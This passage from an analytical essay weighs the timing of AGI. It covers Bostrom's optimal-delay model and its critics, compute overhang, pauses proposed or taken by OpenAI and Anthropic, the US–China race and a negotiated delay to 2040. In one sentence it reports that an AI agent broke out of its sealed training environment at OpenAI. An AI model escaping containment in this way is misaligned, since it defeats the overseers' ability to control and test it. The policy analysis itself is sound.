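These rates are assumptions, and the windfall depends on the new system being safe to study and giving honest help. Soares expected developers under pressure to misuse this period. Christiano's exchange also involves models only slightly better than today's, so Bostrom's ratio for the period after AGI doesn't show that the exchange would be a good one.

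Extra years before AGI are still valuable, even if time after AGI is more valuable. With a starting risk of 50% and Bostrom's lower rate, a 16-month pause after AGI reduces the risk to 26%. Five more years of work before AGI, followed by the same pause, reduces it to 20%. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, those five years add about half a percentage point of background risk and remove six points of AI risk. People who can have only one should prefer time after AGI, but they should take both if they can. They may not get time after AGI at all because, as Bostrom notes, whoever leads the AI race today is only a small number of months ahead.

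### Whose lives count

Bostrom still recommends moving quickly toward AGI and pausing briefly before full deployment. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away by default, safety improves by 5% a year and the starting risk is 50%. By his measure, the best course is to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 16 months.

He arrives at a short wait because he measures outcomes by the remaining life expectancy of people now alive, which he assumes would rise from 40 years to about 1,400 if superintelligence went well and cured aging. In his basic model, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. The risk at launch is still about 19%, but waiting longer would lose more expected years of life to ordinary causes of death than further safety work would save. Binder's formula, applied to humanity's survival with the same starting risk and rate of progress,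 gives a wait of nearly 40 years and a final risk of about 1%.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objects to Bostrom's criteria. Bostrom counts only people who already exist, although his earlier work helped make future generations central to the subject. He also counts the length and quality of their lives but largely ignores what they want. Many people care what happens to humanity after they die, and Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom also doesn't discuss consent. Häggström admits that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble.

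Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because old people want a longer delay for their grandchildren's sake and young people want a shorter one for their grandparents' sake. This doesn't answer the objection about people not yet born. He leaves them for future work and says that his results don't by themselves support any policy. The objection doesn't affect his arithmetic, but it greatly limits its use. Someone who gives substantial weight to future generations can accept all his assumptions about safety progress and still want a much longer wait.

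Even by Bostrom's own standard, the case for developing AI quickly weakens if medicine improves. He supposes we could foresee today a treatment that would reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years. Living people could then wait 50 years for safer AI with a lower risk of death than they now face over ten years.

The case for haste also weakens if the pessimists are right about alignment. In the earlier example, where the risk is 90% until someone finds a solution, an immediate launch gives each living person a 10% chance of a good outcome. If the yearly chance of a solution is 2% and the yearly chance of dying is 2.5%, a person has about a 44% chance of living to see alignment solved. Waiting gives people now alive better odds as long as the yearly chance of a solution is above roughly 0.3%.

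## Whether slowing AI on purpose lowers or raises the risk

Critics of deliberately slowing AI think a pause would cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended, or would let more careless developers take the lead.

### The case for slowing down

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace challenged the view, long held by many people who worried about AI, that slowing it was hopeless. She pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies without a world government, including human cloning, nuclear power and many kinds of medical research. She also doubted that AI is an arms race every country has to join. If AI is likely to kill everyone, including the winner, even a purely selfish country has little reason to race.

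In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Institute wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to agree on shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, but didn't promise a solution to alignment in that time. The leading companies did not pause. In Binder's model, six months of safety progress at 10% a year lowers a 20% step risk only to 19%, so nearly all the benefit would have had to come from rules that outlasted the pause.

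Support has since spread inside those companies. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees wrote in a letter that society may need "the option to buy time", according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter.

### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is computing power that builds up unused during a pause and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. This makes pausing dangerous only if hardware keeps improving while training is stopped, developers can use the better hardware as soon as they restart, and the jump does more harm than the extra years do good.

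Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. After a five-year pause, a developer with the same budget could train a model with four times as much computing power. That is a small increase by the standards of the field. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold every year, mostly because developers spend more, and that GPT-4 took roughly 70 times as much as GPT-3. Five years of cheaper chips would therefore cancel about one year of the pause.

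The overhang is much larger if factories keep making AI chips during the pause and companies keep installing them to serve customers. The table assumes that training compute would grow 4.5-fold a year without a pause, and that a developer can use the same share of the world's chips after the pause as before it.

| During a five-year pause | Jump at the end | Normal growth this equals | Delay that remains |
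|---|---|---|---|
| Chips get cheaper, budgets stay the same | 4-fold | 0.9 years | 4.1 years |
| The stock of AI computing power doubles every year | 32-fold | 2.3 years | 2.7 years |
| The stock triples every year, as in 2025 | 243-fold | 3.7 years | 1.3 years |

The remaining delay could shrink further if researchers keep finding better algorithms. Still, AGI arrives later in every row than it would have without the pause. The pause is harmful on balance only if the sudden jump adds more risk than the remaining delay removes. That might happen in the bottom row, where developers would go through several years' worth of growth in one training run, with no chance to observe milder failures along the way.

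The bottom row is also the least likely, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train new models on them. Governments could also cap hardware, since one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Or governments could let developers resume in steps, raising the permitted size of a training run a little each year. An overhang is dangerous only if somebody is allowed to use all of it at once. This is one reason it doesn't trouble MIRI, which calls for a halt with no end date.

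### What OpenAI argued then and now

The best-known version of the overhang argument came from OpenAI. In February 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe, and that many at the company thought the safest combination was a short timeline with a slow takeoff. AGI would then arrive before much spare hardware had built up, and coordination seemed easier if it came soon.

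One reader asked why someone worried about an overhang would raise money to make more AI chips, as Altman later did. Another found the term confusing because, if AGI came very early, developers could still spend much more on computing power, and that room for growth is also a kind of overhang. This was a serious objection in 2023, because the largest training runs still cost far less than big companies could afford.

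*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues more carefully that the overhang is plausibly smaller now than it will be later, though this may not hold over a long enough period. But even if short timelines make takeoff slower, and a slow takeoff is safer, short timelines are safer overall only if time during takeoff is valuable enough to make up for the years given up beforehand. This was the crux of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith, and Altman's post didn't settle it.

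In September 2026, Altman backed Amodei's call for a slowdown (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). On November 30, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes that laboratories agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people, with limits that loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

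Altman got his short timeline and is now asking for the slow takeoff that was supposed to go with it, so this is less of a reversal than it looks. Constantin reports that an AI agent broke out of its sealed training environment at OpenAI, and that in September the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. OpenAI says the pause came at "a real competitive cost". The 2023 argument included little about that loss, though a slow takeoff requires the leading companies to hold back when they would lose the most by doing so.

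### The AI Pause Debate

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, by the AI researcher Nora Belrose, made the fullest case against a pause in the EA Forum's September 2023 debate on pausing AI. Belrose mainly argued that alignment researchers learn by trying methods on real models and seeing what fails, so a pause would limit them to outdated systems or to theory, which she thought had produced little before large language models. She also expected any realistic pause to leave out some countries and most hardware. Research would then move to less careful places, she argued, and progress would be abrupt once the pause ended.

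David Manheim, who argued for a moratorium in *What's in a Pause?*, agreed that a short pause with nothing to follow it would be a poor policy. He wanted governments to build permanent oversight that let developers go on only with systems they had shown to be safe enough, so there would be no date when everyone started again at full speed. Much of Belrose's case is about pauses that fail, while Manheim's is about one that works, so a good deal of their disagreement is over how likely governments are to make a pause work.

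Belrose's feedback argument is different because it would apply even to a perfectly enforced pause. But it has weakened since 2023, because researchers could still study existing models during a pause, and those models are now much closer to AGI than GPT-4 was. If her argument was right in 2023, it was a reason to delay a pause until researchers had models closer to AGI to study.

Another participant, Matthew Barnett, argued that a pause becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts. As hardware and algorithms improve, smaller groups can build a dangerous system, so governments have to watch more people to stop them. A pause of many decades might require worldwide surveillance. Supporters of a pause reply that governments already restrict nuclear material and chemical weapons without global tyranny, and that large data centers are no harder to control. This is a good reply as long as training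 a dangerous model requires a large data center.

### If only one side slows down

In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked the US vice president, JD Vance, whether the government should pause AI if it became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. People who oppose any American slowdown often share this worry, and argue that if only the United States slows down, China will catch up and take less care.

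AI developers are close enough together that rivals could plausibly catch up with one that slowed down. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A commenter there, Roger Dearnaley, illustrated why a worried company might keep going. In his example, the chance of success is 80% if that company builds superintelligence and 60% if anyone else does, so dropping out would double the risk from 20% to 40%.

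Suppose that instead of dropping out of the race, the careful company uses six months of its lead for safety work. If safety progresses at 10% a year, the company's own risk falls from 20% to 19%, and the delay lowers overall risk only if it adds less than about a 5% chance of losing the race. If safety progresses at 100% a year, as it might with a nearly finished system to study, the company's risk falls to 12% and that limit rises to 28%. Delaying can therefore reduce the overall risk, and it helps most near the end of development. A company that uses its lead earlier may have none left for the months when Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest.

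Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in his 2022 essay *Racing Through a Minefield* that a careful AI developer wants to stay ahead of careless ones, but moving faster makes it more likely to cause a catastrophe itself. He suggested that careful developers change the conditions of this competition by sharing safety methods with everyone, keeping dangerous knowledge to themselves, and using safe AI to strengthen defenses. They can also help set up monitoring that catches reckless projects anywhere, though none of these measures work if each competitor assumes the others will cheat.

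The claim that China will take less care is the weakest part of the argument. If the Chinese government believes superintelligence may escape its control, it has the same reason for caution as the American government. Amodei's objection is more about power than carelessness. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". An authoritarian government with an obedient superintelligence could be terrible, but people would still control the AI, so it isn't an AI catastrophe as defined here. Someone may reasonably accept a higher risk of extinction to avoid that outcome, but they should acknowledge that doing so doesn't lower the risk of catastrophe.

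There are also options between racing and surrendering. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei wants to keep controls on chip exports while seeking agreement on safety, and he welcomes the Trump administration's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is much less than a treaty with inspections, but it does show that the two governments can discuss the problem.

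*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) goes much further. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research on its own as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. How much of its lead the United States would give up depends on how quickly American officials could recognize that the negotiation had failed.

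### The accelerationist case

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* offers a far better argument for faster technological progress than the claim by some accelerationists that safety worries are an excuse for stagnation. In the paper's model, each level of technology carries a yearly risk of catastrophe. This risk first rises, as people invent dangerous things, and later falls, as richer societies give up more consumption for safety because an extra dollar matters less to rich people and they have more to lose.

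Faster growth shortens the time spent at each level of development. If the dangerous period carries a risk of 0.5% a year and lasts 40 years at the current pace, the total risk is about 18%. At double the pace, the period lasts 20 years and the total risk is about 10%. Stopping partway through would be the worst choice, because the yearly risk would continue for as long as the stop lasted.

This works well for state risks, but superintelligence is mainly a step risk, and moving faster makes the step more dangerous if it reduces the safety work done beforehand. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can raise total risk when speed itself contributes enough to the danger, or when policy is bad enough. AI may well meet both conditions. Companies in a race would bear only a tiny share of the harm from human extinction, so they have weak reasons to invest in as much safety as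 the sensible society in the model would.

Binder's formula gives the step risk below which launching superintelligence at once is best. With a background risk of 0.5% a year, five times the figure used earlier, and safety progress of 10% a year, that threshold is 5%. If safety progresses at just 1% a year, it rises to 33%. The case for haste is therefore strongest for someone who thinks that the world is very dangerous without superintelligence and that safety research is making almost no progress.

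### A negotiated delay to 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that it recommends but doesn't predict. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarizes the aim as slowing the arrival of superintelligence so that the world is ready for it. In the scenario, superintelligence would have come in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to hold it back until 2040. They suppress improvements in algorithms and open AI research to scrutiny. Data centers keep growing, so most of the remaining progress comes from hardware, which inspectors can count.

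The authors give a 5–20% chance that something like this happens. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, still puts the risk of catastrophe at roughly 15% if it does. In 2024 he told the *New York Times* that AI had a 70% chance of destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. Together, the two figures imply that a well-used decade removes nearly four-fifths of the risk. That amounts to safety progress of about 15% a year, three times the rate implied by the Metaculus forecasts and almost twenty times the rate in Lifland's 2022 figures.

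The comparison is rough. Kokotajlo gave the two estimates two years apart, and the earlier one already allowed for some chance of a slowdown. Governments able to agree on Plan A would probably also handle AI better in other ways, so the extra time can't explain the whole difference. The plan also may never happen, and if it would cut the risk by 55 percentage points, a 5–20% chance of it lowers the overall risk by only 3 to 11 points.

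Plan A also creates an overhang. If someone discovers a far more efficient algorithm in 2036, data centers around the world could run it immediately. Some readers would therefore restrict computing power instead and let algorithms improve slowly. Others would restrict the publication of new methods, which conflicts with the plan's openness. Secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether a system is safe and for the two governments to trust each other.

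### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he now thinks companies must slow down enough to get through the current period safely. In November 2026 he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to align the model better and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have turned to other work anyway.

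Lifland's response in December included estimates of how long such measures delay dangerous capabilities. In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones them by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep finding improvements for the next model while they wait to train it.

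Waiting periods do better in the model because they keep each new system from speeding up research on the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei suggests that the law might require 60 to 90 days.

| Wait before a new model may help build the next | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
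| 60–90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Lifland supports these waits but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows without an international agreement. If safety progress cuts the risk by a tenth each year, three days of it would lower a 20% risk by less than 0.02 percentage points. The six weeks may help more than that if they produce better security, because a rival that stole the model would erase the lead Anthropic might later need in order to slow down.
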